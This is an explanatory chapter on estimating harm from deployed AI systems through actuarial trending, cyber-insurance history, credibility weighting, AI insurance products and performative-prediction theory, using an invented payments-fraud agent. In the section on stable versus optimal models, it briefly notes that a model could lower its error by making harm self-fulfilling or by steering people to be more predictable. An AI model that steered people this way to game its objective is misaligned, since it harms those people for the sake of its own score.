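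Insurers usually fit frequency and severity separately, because the two can move in opposite directions. If customers agree to pay more of each loss themselves, small claims disappear, so frequency falls and the average remaining claim gets larger. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives an example from medicine. In the 1970s, about one US patient in 10,000 died under anaesthesia. By the 1990s such deaths were a tenth as common, but the average payment per paid malpractice claim had risen.

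The same blueprint suggests that AI incidents may be following this pattern. Between 2023 and 2025, its index of incidents roughly doubled each year, while its index of use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the period, even as the worst incidents became more expensive. The data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions, but they are a good reason not to summarise AI risk in a single trend.

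Trends can also differ between groups. Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026) reports that the insurer Chubb's average cyber claim nearly doubled in size for large businesses. Applying that rate to a shop with five employees would make little sense.

The choice of data can matter as much as the choice of curve. Werner and Modlin fit trends to 20 overlapping twelve-month periods, and then to only the most recent ones:

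| Data used | Frequency, per year | Severity, per year | Average loss per unit of exposure, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 periods | −1.7% | +0.5% | −1.2% |
| Last 8 periods | −1.2% | +1.2% | −0.1% |
| Last 4 periods | −1.5% | +3.3% | +1.9% |

Over four and a half years, the first row implies a fall of about 5%, and the last row implies a rise of about 9%. The last four periods may reflect a real change, but each shares three-quarters of its data with the next, so they contain less information than four separate years would.

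Two-step trending is for cases where the past rate of change will not continue. The actuary uses one rate to bring old losses up to the present and another to project them into the future:

$$\text{trend factor} = (1+g_1)^{t_1} \times (1+g_2)^{t_2}.$$

In the textbook's example, losses change by −1% a year over the two years to the latest data and by +2% a year over the next two and a half years. The combined factor is 0.98 × 1.05, or about 1.03. Using −1% throughout would have given 0.96.

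Two-step trending is useful when a one-off shift has produced the past trend. In the payments example, the average loss rose from $1.00 to $1.50 when the high-risk group's share of requests doubled. An analyst who treated this as a trend of 50% a year would forecast $2.25 for the following year. If the group's share has stopped growing, the forecast should stay at $1.50. Two-step trending lets the analyst forecast a different trend from the past one, but someone still has to judge whether the share has stopped growing.

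A rule change can also look like a trend. If a new law raises payments by 10%, the average payment will climb until every claim falls under the new law. An actuary who has already adjusted for the law must remove that climb from the trend. Launching a fraud screen can cause the same mistake, because losses fall for a while afterward. Extrapolating that fall would mean assuming that the company launches the screen again every year.

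Werner and Modlin explain why development and trend don't count the same growth twice, even though both increase old losses. In their example, trend adjusts an average loss from July 2010 to the prices of January 2013, when a similar loss would happen under the new policies. Development then covers the 18 months that the later loss will take to settle.

### What the US standard on trending requires

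Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 13 (ASOP 13), *Trending Procedures in Property/Casualty Insurance* (Actuarial Standards Board, 2009), sets out how actuaries in the US should estimate trends. Under the standard, actuaries should choose data that suit the trend and consider how reliable the data are, what period they cover and how closely they relate to what is being forecast. Actuaries should also consider known distortions, including catastrophes, seasonal patterns, and changes in coverage, claims handling or the types of risk.

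Under the standard, actuaries should also consider economic and social influences that could have a significant effect, and when each one operates. Social influences include changes in how readily people make claims and in how courts treat those claims. They are the standard's closest equivalent to people's responses to a deployment. But the standard describes them as changes in society and does not separately require actuaries to estimate how people will respond to the insurer's own decisions.

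The standard also doesn't require actuaries to identify turning points. It mentions them only in a background appendix, which says that the difficulty of spotting them has helped create a need for more sophisticated methods. The appendix also says that actuaries rely on extrapolating past insurance data unless there are strong indications against it. An actuary could therefore follow the standard carefully and still miss a sudden break.

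The rules on disclosure are more useful for an AI harm model. Actuaries should state the purpose of the trend estimate and any adjustments that could materially change the result. They may also need to disclose which assumptions or methods have changed since the last analysis. Their records should let another qualified actuary judge whether the work is reasonable. For the payments company, this would mean recording who chose the factor for users' behaviour and why.

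### Updating the payments estimate

Suppose the invented company's records for its first six months with the agent show losses of $1.00 per request. Three months have passed since then, and the company wants a forecast for the year that starts twelve months from now. Every fraud costs about $500, so there are no extreme losses to remove.

The company has just added a step in which customers confirm the recipient of each unusual payment. It reviews past frauds and estimates that this step would have stopped a fifth of them. It also expects customers to check payments less carefully once they trust the step, and guesses that this will raise losses by 10%.

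| Adjustment | Factor | Loss per request | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded losses | – | $1.00 | Company records |
| Fraud that customers report late | 1.25 | $1.25 | Past reporting pattern |
| Confirmation step (direct effect) | 0.80 | $1.00 | Review of past frauds |
| Customers who then check less (indirect effect) | 1.10 | $1.10 | Judgement |
| Trend to the present | 1.06 | $1.17 | About 12% a year for half a year |
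| Trend to the forecast period | 1.15^1.5 ≈ 1.23 | $1.44 | Judgement: 15% a year for 1.5 years |

In one line, the calculation is

$$\$1.00 \times 1.25 \times 0.80 \times 1.10 \times 1.06 \times 1.15^{1.5} \approx \$1.44.$$

The midpoint of the six months of records was half a year ago, and the midpoint of the forecast year is a year and a half away. The company uses a higher rate for the future because it expects cheap AI tools to help fraudsters.

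The forecast is 44% above the recorded figure, and much of it depends on the two judgements. If customers kept checking as carefully as before, the forecast would be $1.31. If their carelessness raised losses by 25%, it would be $1.63, and the confirmation step would have no net effect, because 0.80 × 1.25 = 1. If fraud grew by 50% a year instead of 15%, the forecast would be $2.14. The company should publish these alternatives along with the $1.44, since its old records can't rule them out.

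*Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, which would mean more than four doublings in the eighteen months to the middle of the forecast year. An insurer that sells one-year policies has to look that far ahead. A company managing its own agent can limit its forecast to the next three months, for which a trend of 15% a year adds about 2%. Its guess about the future trend then matters much less than the late reports and the change in customers' behaviour.

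### When the trend breaks: cyber insurance after 2019

Trending extrapolates and treats the causes of change as external, so it works best when change is gradual and the forecaster's own actions contribute little to it. Neither condition held for US cyber insurance after 2019. Ransomware attacks surged in 2020, although estimates of the increase differ widely. The *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2021) from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, cites one source for a 62% rise since 2019 and another for a 400% rise in 2020 alone. According to Reinsurance News, part of the background was the sudden move to remote work, which weakened many organisations' security.

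Insurers did not anticipate the surge when they set their prices. The average cost of a policy rose by only 0.38% in 2020. Among the 20 largest insurers, the average loss ratio (losses as a share of premiums) rose from 44.6% to 66.9%.

Insurers then changed their prices, their terms and their demands on customers. Premium income at US-based insurers rose by 75.3% in 2021 and 50.5% in 2022, according to the NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025). In some industries insurers cut the most they would pay from $10 million to $5 million, and they made customers bear more of each loss. They began scanning applicants' networks before offering cover. Over time they converged on minimum security requirements, such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login).

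*US Cyber Loss Ratios Returned to 2019 Levels in 2022* (Ayers 2023) reports that the loss ratio was back to 45% by 2022, about the same as in 2019. But dividing losses by the number of policies, instead of by premiums, gives a different picture. The last column below is a rough estimate from the published premiums, policy counts and loss ratios. It assumes that insurers earned half of each year's premiums in the following year.

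| Year | Premium per policy | Loss ratio | Estimated losses per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $680 | 44.6% | $300 |
| 2020 | $690 | 66.9% | $460 |
| 2021 | $1,290 | 67% | $650 |
| 2022 | $1,860 | 45% | $710 |

The loss ratios for 2019 and 2020 cover only the largest insurers, and the average policy may have changed in size, so the last column is only approximate. Still, losses per policy appear to have more than doubled in three years, while the loss ratio ended where it began. The ratio fell in 2022 mainly because prices rose. Anyone monitoring an AI system should be wary of any measure of harm that divides by revenue.

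Extrapolation would have failed at the start and end of the episode. A trend fitted to calm years would have missed the jump of about 50% in 2020. An actuary who then assumed a further 50% a year would have forecast about $690 for 2021, close to the estimate, but more than $1,000 for 2022, which was far too high.

The slowdown in 2022 has several possible causes, and each belongs in a different step of the method. Lower limits reduce losses directly. Any security improvements that firms made to get cover are an indirect effect. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that requiring multi-factor authentication much earlier might have reduced the surge. Insurers may also have turned away the riskiest firms, which would improve their results without making any firm safer. Outside conditions changed too. According to *US Cyber-Insurance Market Saw Dramatic Premium Growth in 2022*, the rating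 agency AM Best credited fewer ransomware attacks as well as higher prices and stricter selection of customers.

Market totals can't separate these causes. Security requirements probably prevented some losses, because insurers made them a condition of cover when the threat was greatest, but the totals don't show how many. To find out, an insurer would have to compare similar firms that adopted the same control at different times for reasons unrelated to their risk.

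The direction has since reversed. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that the loss ratio rose for a second year in 2025, to 53%, and that by March 2026 prices had fallen for eight quarters in a row, so some of the rise comes from cheaper policies. But according to the NAIC, the number of claims had already grown by almost 40% in 2024, when the number of policies barely changed. The average ransom payment among clients of the insurance broker Aon fell by 77% that year. All of these figures predate the rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026. An insurer setting prices for 2027 therefore has to rely mostly on earlier losses to judge how much of that rise will last and how far its own security demands will reduce it.

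## Weighing scarce new data against older estimates

The invented payments company has forecast a loss of $1.44 per request. Suppose the first 3 million requests of the forecast year then show losses of $2.10 per request, after an allowance for late reports. Actuaries combine two such figures with credibility theory:

$$\text{estimate} = Z \times \text{new figure} + (1-Z) \times \text{old estimate}, \qquad Z = \frac{w}{w+K}.$$

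Z is the credibility weight, a number from 0 to 1, and w is the exposure behind the new figure, here 3 million requests. This version of Z is the Bühlmann–Straub formula, published in 1970. K is the amount of exposure at which the new figure gets half the weight. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, gives its definition:

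$$K = \frac{\text{average variance within a risk}}{\text{variance of the true averages between risks}}.$$

An insurer calculates this fraction across many customers and uses their overall average as the "old estimate". For the payments company, the numerator measures how much losses fluctuate while the underlying risk stays the same, and the denominator measures how far the true risk tends to be from the old estimate. K is therefore higher when the data are noisy and lower when the old estimate is unreliable.

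If K is 7 million requests, Z is 3/(3 + 7) = 0.3, and the new estimate is 0.3 × $2.10 + 0.7 × $1.44 = $1.64.

A K of 7 million is very high for this company. Losses of $2.10 per request over 3 million requests mean about 12,600 frauds of $500 each. If the frauds were independent, chance would typically move the average by only about two cents. With an old estimate that tends to be 30 cents off, K would then be about 8,000 requests, and the company could practically ignore the old estimate of $1.44. The average over 3 million requests would have to swing by about 46 cents, with no lasting change in risk, for K to be 7 million. That could happen if gangs attack thousands of accounts at once and then move on. The company should therefore estimate K from how much its loss rate has varied between periods, because treating frauds as independent would make almost any new figure look credible.

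### When a new release changes the risk

The formula assumes that each risk has a fixed underlying rate, so all the new data describe the same rate. Jang considers this roughly true of human drivers, who change slowly as a group, but not of driverless cars, whose risk can change overnight with each software release.

Suppose the payments company released a new version of its agent partway through, and only the last 1 million requests went through it. If the company counts only those requests, Z falls to 1/(1 + 7) = 0.125. The estimate then drops from $1.64 to $1.52, even though losses are still $2.10 per request. Even if losses had risen to $3.00 per request over the last million, the estimate would still be only about $1.64.

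Part of the problem is that the company has kept K at 7 million. The old estimate describes earlier versions too, so the release has also made it less reliable. If the release doubles the typical gap between the old estimate and the truth, the variance in K's denominator quadruples and K falls to 1.75 million. Z is then 0.36 and the estimate is $1.68, slightly higher than before the release.

Even with stable software, a large K makes the estimate adjust slowly. If losses had permanently risen to $2.10, the company would need about 39 million requests at that rate before its estimate reached $2.00. By then the company would probably have changed the agent again, and fraudsters would have responded to the change.

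Throwing out the other 2 million requests also wastes information if the two versions are similar. A hierarchical model avoids this by estimating a separate effect for each version and pulling the estimates towards each other, most strongly where data are scarce.

### Testing the method on driverless cars

Jang built such a model for Waymo's driverless taxis. The crash data came from reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator. The data cover 648 crashes from June 2025 to April 2026 in which the driverless system was confirmed to be in control. The reports don't include miles driven, so Jang estimated them at about 116 million from totals Waymo had published.

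The study first applied the classical formula to each city. Rates are crashes per million miles.

| City | Crashes | Miles (millions) | City's own rate | Z | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

These weights imply a K of about 56 million miles. Austin has the highest rate but the fewest miles, so the formula moves its estimate most of the way to the overall average of 5.59. Yet chance is a poor explanation for Austin's high rate, because it had 74 crashes when the average rate would have produced about 41, give or take 6.

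K is so large because Jang measured how much crash rates varied between quarters and software versions within each city. If crashes were purely random at a steady rate, K would be less than 1 million miles, and every city's weight would be above 0.9. So the low weights come mainly from instability within the cities, some of which may come from the mileage estimates. Jang divided the miles by each city's share of Waymo's total mileage up to December 2025. This overstates the crash rate wherever the service has recently grown fastest, which may partly explain why Austin looks so bad.

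The full model breaks the crash rate into parts:

$$\log(\text{rate}) = \text{base} + \text{driving conditions} + \text{city effect} + \text{version effect} + \text{city-version effect}.$$

The last term allows for software that works well in Phoenix but badly in San Francisco. The four city effects were all close to zero, with wide margins of error. The cities may still differ, because four cities are too few to separate city effects from the model's six measures of driving conditions, which include rain, fog and the density of intersections.

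To test the model, Jang left out each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. The score was the log-likelihood, which is closer to zero when the model gave what happened a higher probability. A single rate for all cities scored −133, and a model with city effects scored −28. Phoenix alone accounts for more than three-quarters of the difference, because its crash rate was so far below the others. Jang's abstract describes this as an improvement over "no pooling", but a single shared rate is complete pooling. The test therefore shows that treating all cities as identical is dangerous, but not how much a city with its own data gains by borrowing from the others.

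Jang also tried basing each city's estimate more heavily on data from similar cities, judging similarity from road maps, census data and records of fatal crashes. This scored −30, no better than treating the cities as interchangeable. Simulations suggested that, even if these similarities mattered, a study would need about twelve cities to have an 80% chance of favouring this method over a simpler measure of similarity.

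The data are of little use for estimating the effect of software updates, which is what someone maintaining a harm model most needs to know. They include only three version labels, and one of them covers about 99% of the crashes. The fitted model gives that version a crash rate roughly 14 to 16 times those of the other two. A gap this large probably reflects missing data more than bad driving, since the public sources don't break mileage down by version.

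The forecasts for new cities have a related problem. The model predicts 0.68 crashes per million miles in Miami, 0.98 in Denver and 1.18 in Boston, all far below the lowest observed rate, Phoenix's 2.90. The published formula for new cities leaves out the version effect. Adding the effect of the main version would multiply the forecasts by about six, to between 4 and 7, in line with the existing cities. The paper treats three crashes in a new city's first million miles as a bad result, although that would be about the same as Phoenix's rate.

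An insurer would also need to know which crashes lead to claims and how much those claims cost. The reports include every crash regardless of fault, but Waymo's rate of liability claims in an earlier study was only about 0.43 per million miles. Jang's model doesn't cover the size of losses.

### The human benchmark moves too

People often judge driverless cars against human drivers, whose crash rate is also changing. Jang cites an earlier comparison covering 25.3 million Waymo miles, during which there were nine property damage claims and two injury claims. That was 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human-driven vehicles in the same areas. The reductions were 86% and 90% when Waymo was compared with only the newest human-driven vehicles, many of which have features such as automatic braking.

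This small difference implies that the newest human-driven vehicles had about 14% fewer property claims than human-driven vehicles overall. As older cars leave the road, Waymo's advantage will shrink even if its own record stays the same. A harm model that expresses risk as a percentage of the human rate therefore needs to include the date of that rate as well.

### Pricing without a loss history

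Many uses of AI have no claims yet, so w is zero and the estimate rests entirely on other evidence. Zhu recommends starting with what the system is allowed to do, such as moving money or changing records, and what controls limit it. The insurer then writes a library of possible losses, such as a fraud carried out through an agent or an outage at a model provider. It estimates the cost of each from similar claims under cyber, product liability and professional liability policies. Finally, it maps which customers depend on the same providers, because their losses could occur at the same time.

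Xu and colleagues put part of this into practice for AI agents. They used written rules to set the cost of each scenario and 31 public cases to calibrate the scale of the dollar amounts. To check that they had not missed any major type of loss, they compared their categories with 10,037 entries in a public database of security incidents. Experts reviewed 300 of the resulting labels and accepted 295.

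That agreement shows the rules are reasonable but can't confirm the amounts, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They say their results are useful for comparing policies but are not final insurance rates. They also restrict the method to agents with a defined job and limited permissions, because an agent that sets its own goals has no comparable history.

Their simulations also show that a good estimate of the average loss isn't enough to keep an insurer solvent. In the simulated portfolio, premiums based on expected losses usually failed to cover claims and administrative costs. Adding a large charge based on the average of the worst 5% of losses raised the solvency rate from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers then bought the insurance.

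Tests of the system itself are another substitute for claims data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends using test scores as an input to pricing. In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) built the loss records for a simulated insurance market from such tests. An AI agent carried out 68,058 office tasks, such as cleaning up files and drafting emails, in an isolated workspace. A program checked each task for failures and rule violations, which the researchers converted into dollar losses using fixed rules.

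Such tests can produce plenty of data on how often an agent makes a mistake, but much less on what a mistake costs, since the designers choose the conversion into dollars. The tests also leave out most of people's reactions to the agent. An insurer could use test results as the old estimate in the credibility formula, but it should then choose a low K so that real claims can quickly outweigh them.

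Relying on results from other AI systems is risky too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several companies' models. The results varied greatly, although the models were about equally capable and of similar age. The paper attributes most of the variation to differences in safeguards, so an average across models could be badly wrong for any one of them.

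### Asking experts about disasters that have not happened

The rarest harms need a different kind of evidence. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) take terrorism insurance as their model. In 2024, a US government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from property damage, business interruption and workers' compensation claims after an invented attack in Atlanta. In the scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner, and the instructions specify the amount of explosive, the wind and the area affected.

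The detail lets an insurer answer the question by looking up which of its customers are inside the contaminated area. But the exercise covers only what the attack would cost, not how likely it is, which is harder to estimate for something that has never happened.

Carpenter and colleagues propose a continuing process for advanced AI. One group would write detailed disaster scenarios, underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each, and both groups would revise their work over several rounds while, the paper argues, remaining independent. The paper also divides disasters into three categories: those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of yet. A model fitted only to past losses leaves out the second and third categories, and the process is meant to move disasters from the third into the second.

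This should make omissions less likely, but it doesn't make the probabilities accurate. Experts would probably disagree widely about them, as they did about quantities in the cyber misuse study by Murray and colleagues. It would be sensible to publish the range of experts' answers with the average, and to record the reasons for each answer so that someone can update it when the facts change.

### What insurers do now

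Many existing policies don't mention AI, so they may cover AI losses that the insurer never priced. Insurers call this "silent AI". *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) still found most insurers silent on AI and no clear standard for the wording.

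Some insurers are responding with exclusions. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three. Under the broadest, a general liability policy no longer pays when generative AI leads to physical injuries, damaged property, or personal and advertising injury. Another removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injuries and damage from products and completed work.

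The broadest exclusion defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text, images and code (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). That definition could cover much ordinary business software, and Lyons expects disputes over what the exclusions include. The concern behind the exclusions is reasonable. In Lyons's example, a faulty AI inspection system passes an entire production run of defective goods, and that one error leads to thousands of identical claims.

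How widely insurers will use the ISO exclusions will become clear only as customers renew their policies, though a lawyer quoted by Jergler had seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use them. Some insurers have written their own exclusions. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) reports that W.R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for several types of professional and management liability insurance.

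Other insurers cover AI explicitly. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some UK insurers are adding explicit AI cover to their main commercial policies, while US insurers still focus on exclusions. *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) reports that the insurer CFC added AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September 2026. Zhu lists several dedicated products. One from Armilla, backed by the Lloyd's insurance market, covers damage from an AI system's errors even when nobody has hacked the system.

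Another product on Zhu's list, aiSure, pays when an AI model misses an agreed level of performance. Zhu suggests that such cover would suit fraud models. The invented payments company should check that the contract measures accuracy on a sample of cases where the agent doesn't intervene. In the company's ordinary records, a fraud that the agent prevented looks like a wrong prediction, so a contract based on those records might pay out because the agent is working.

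Exclusions also affect future harm models, because a loss that no policy covers doesn't produce a claim. Broad exclusions would therefore slow the collection of the data that insurers say they lack. Silent cover, where a policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes AI losses, does produce claims, but insurers may file them as ordinary cyber or liability claims. Zhu therefore recommends recording AI-specific causes from the first claim.

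### Can existing methods keep up?

Zhu argues that AI insurers can adapt the methods cyber insurers used when they, too, lacked a long claims history. Cyber insurers used scenarios, limits on their total exposure and reinsurance (insurance for insurers) until they had more data. Zhu argues that AI insurers shouldn't wait for statistically credible records, because competitors will have shaped the market by then.

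*Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives another favourable example, nuclear power, which insurers priced remarkably accurately from at least the 1970s despite having very little data. But the paper argues that insurers' usual approach probably won't work for AI agents. Insurers normally start with limited cover and expand it as their data improve. By the time they have enough data on an agent, the agent has changed. The paper recommends repeated testing instead. Its lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risk and has a commercial interest in such testing, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

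Afroze goes further and argues that AI agents break the basic conditions for insurance, because their losses may come from design choices instead of chance, last year's data may already be out of date, and companies can greatly change their own risk. Afroze proposes mutual pools in which AI developers and users share each other's losses, modelled on the clubs that shipowners have run since 1855. These clubs now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. A pool can survive underpricing more easily than an ordinary insurer if its members agree to pay more after a bad year. It still needs a harm model to set each member's contribution.

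The historical examples only partly support the optimists. Cyber insurers recovered from the surge in ransomware, but only after their losses jumped and they raised prices sharply. Nuclear plants change slowly. The blueprint estimates that the cycle of building, using and learning from a system takes about 50 years for nuclear plants and about 8 months for AI agents. A short cycle makes old data less useful but also brings new data sooner.

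The credibility formula suggests judging a particular case by comparing K with how much experience a system gathers before its risk changes. If the payments company handles 3 million requests between major releases and K stays at 7 million, Z never rises above 0.3, however many years the company keeps records. If frauds are close to independent and K is only a few thousand, a few days of data may be enough. Existing methods can therefore work well for frequent, small losses, even when the system changes every few months, but not for a failure that drains thousands of accounts at once, because the agent may go through dozens of releases without one. For such failures, the company will still depend on scenarios and on limits to how much money the agent can move without a person's approval.

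## Retraining the model, and where repeated retraining ends up

A company that has gathered enough new data will usually refit its model and deploy the result. The refitted model changes which requests the agent holds, and so changes the next batch of data. In the invented payments example, the high-risk group has a risk without action of 10 frauds per 1,000 requests, and raising the prediction by 1 per 1,000 lowers fraud by 0.5 (s = 10 and b = −0.5). If the company keeps refitting, its predictions go 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25, 6.88 and so on, halving the distance to the final value each time. They settle at

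$$q = \frac{s}{1-b} = \frac{10}{1.5} \approx 6.67.$$

When the model predicts 6.67 frauds per 1,000 requests, the agent stops a third of the fraud and the company records 6.67 per 1,000. The prediction is now exactly right, so the next refit changes nothing. But under the first model, which predicted 10, fraud was only 5. Retraining has raised the group's losses from $2.50 to $3.33 per request because the agent now holds fewer requests.

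### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so that retraining returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error on the data its own deployment produces, among all the models that someone could deploy. In symbols,

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big], \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big].$$

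"Performative Prediction" gives the example of a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX. The true probability of heads is ½ + μX + bθX, so when μ and b are positive, a prediction further from ½ makes the coin more biased. Under squared error, the stable model, which retraining leaves unchanged, has θ = μ/(1 − b). The optimal model, which has the lowest error after its own effect on the coin is counted, has θ = μ/(1 − 2b).

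Take μ = 0.2 and b = 0.2. When X is +1, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads, and heads come up 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, although heads come up only 77% of the time. It is badly calibrated but has a slightly lower average error (0.183 instead of 0.188), because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin easier to predict.

In the payments example, the two models are much further apart. If the straight-line response held all the way to zero fraud, a prediction of 20 per 1,000 would stop all fraud in the group. The average squared error per request would be 0.0004, compared with 0.0066 for the stable model, and no other prediction would have a lower error. The performatively optimal model predicts 20 frauds per 1,000 requests when there are none. The company might like having no fraud, but the error doesn't include the legitimate payments that the agent held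 to achieve it. Where predictions are self-fulfilling, a model could lower its error by making harm more certain. A system that can steer people could similarly lower its error by making their behavior more predictable.

Stability is also easier to check than optimality. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, a developer only has to refit a model to the data produced by deploying it and see whether the model changes. To confirm that a model is optimal, the developer would have to know how every other model would perform on the data that its own deployment would have produced.

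### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a single stable model if the world's response is weak enough compared with the shape of the prediction error. The theorem uses three quantities:

- **Sensitivity (ε)** limits how far the data move when the model changes. If the settings of two models differ by some amount, the distributions they produce differ by at most ε times that amount. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that cases would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
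- **Smoothness (L)** limits how fast the slope of the error changes when the settings or the data change.
- **Strong convexity (c)** requires the error to curve upwards everywhere at a rate of at least c, like a bowl, so that it has one clear lowest point.

Retraining settles if ε < c/L. After t rounds, the remaining distance satisfies

$$\lVert\theta_t - \theta_{\text{stable}}\rVert \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon L}{c}\right)^{t} \lVert\theta_0 - \theta_{\text{stable}}\rVert.$$

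The proof compares two models before and after one round of retraining. Their settings start a distance d apart. By sensitivity, their data are at most εd apart, and by smoothness, the slopes of the two average-error curves then differ by at most Lεd at any point. One curve's slope is zero at its lowest point, so the other curve's slope there is at most Lεd. That other curve bends upwards at a rate of at least c, so its lowest point is at most Lεd/c away. The two lowest points are the retrained models' settings, so one round multiplies the distance by at most εL/c. If this factor is below 1, repeated rounds move every starting model towards the same point.

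For a single predicted rate with squared error, c and L are both 2 and ε is the absolute value of b, so the condition is that b lies between −1 and 1. With b = −0.5, the distance halves every round, as above.

The theorem's conclusion can fail if any one of its conditions is not met. For example, if the error is shaped like a straight line instead of a bowl, retraining can jump between the two most extreme models, however weak the feedback is. The theorem needs the error to curve enough on every single case, and common errors such as log loss, and squared error in a regression with several features, do not. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, note that developers have to add a penalty before the theorem covers these errors.

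But retraining often settles even when the theorem can't guarantee it. Perdomo and colleagues used 18,357 real credit records to simulate a bank whose applicants changed features such as their number of open credit lines to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds under weak feedback but failed to settle under strong feedback. A version that takes only one small step per round also settled under weak feedback, although none of the tests met the condition that guarantees it will settle.

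### How far a stable model is from the optimal one

Perdomo and colleagues also limit the distance between stable and optimal models:

$$\lVert\theta_{\text{optimal}} - \theta_{\text{stable}}\rVert \le \frac{2R\varepsilon}{c},$$

where R is the fastest rate at which the error can change as the data change. This is reassuring when ε is tiny. For the payments group, R and c are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the limit is 1, or 1,000 frauds per 1,000 requests. Every possible prediction is within that distance.

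Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, calculate the gap exactly for a simple case with squared error. If the model shifts only the average outcome, the stable model is also optimal. If it also changes the spread, plain retraining is provably suboptimal. Suppose the standard deviation rises by v for each unit of prediction. The stable model's error then exceeds the optimal model's by the fraction

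$$\frac{v^2}{(1-b)^2}.$$

With v = 0.5, the excess is 11% when b is −0.5 and 100% when b is 0.5, so self-fulfilling feedback produces a much larger excess than prevention of the same strength.

When a model predicts travel times, the stable model can also be the optimal one. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) describes a route that fewer people take when the app predicts a slow trip. Suppose the trip usually takes 30 minutes, rain would add 15, and each predicted minute above 30 removes half a minute of delay. On a rainy day, a prediction of 40 minutes comes true, and the model that makes it is both stable and optimal. Fraud is different because each request is either fraudulent or not, so changing the average fraud rate also changes the spread of outcomes. This is why the stable and optimal models differ in the coin and payments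 examples, even though both have a straight-line response.

### When retraining goes round in circles

Suppose the agent reacts more strongly, with b = −1.2. When the model predicts 10 frauds per 1,000, the agent stops all of them. The refitted model predicts zero, so the agent stops holding requests and fraud returns to 10. The next model predicts 10 again, and the cycle continues. A prediction of about 4.55 would be right, since 10 − 1.2 × 4.55 ≈ 4.55, but retraining never reaches it. A manager who looks at the records in a quiet period could easily conclude that the company no longer needs the agent.

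A hard threshold can cause a cycle even when no consistent prediction exists. The agent that holds requests only from groups with a predicted rate above 8 per 1,000 is an example. A group's rate is 5 when the agent holds its requests and 10 when it doesn't, so no prediction can match the outcome it produces. The old proof that some public forecast must come true doesn't apply, because it requires the outcome to respond to the forecast without sudden jumps.

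Keeping old data can stop the swings. If the company with b = −1.2 fits each new model to all rounds so far, weighted equally, its predictions go 10, 0, 5, 4.67, 4.6 and approach 4.55. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that combining data from earlier deployments can speed up convergence more generally. But a model fitted to old data reacts slowly to outside drift.

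The company could also penalise large changes from the previous model. With a suitable penalty, each refit moves the prediction only halfway to the newly recorded rate, so the successive predictions are 10, 5, 4.5 and 4.55. The penalty does not bias the final prediction, since it disappears once the model stops changing.

Kabra and Patel propose this kind of penalty to deal with random variation, which keeps the model from ever settling completely if every refit uses the same number of cases. With b = −0.5 and 10,000 requests per refit, the payments prediction would typically stay about 0.9 per 1,000 away from 6.67. Making the penalty heavier each round removes this fluctuation, but it also gradually stops the model from learning anything new.

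### Stability without conditions on the world

Farina and Perdomo remove all the conditions on how people respond, but they use a weaker sense of stability. Their result concerns regret, which compares the models a developer actually deployed with the best single model in hindsight:

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(Z_t;\theta_t) - \min_{\theta}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(Z_t;\theta).$$

Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks to zero. Several standard methods achieve sublinear regret, including gradient descent for suitable error functions. Refitting to all past data also achieves it if the error function is strongly convex.

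Suppose the developer handles each new case with one of the T deployed models, chosen at random. Farina and Perdomo prove that this mixture is stable to within Regret_T/T, averaged over the data the developer might have drawn. This means no single model would beat the mixture by more than that amount on the data the mixture produces.

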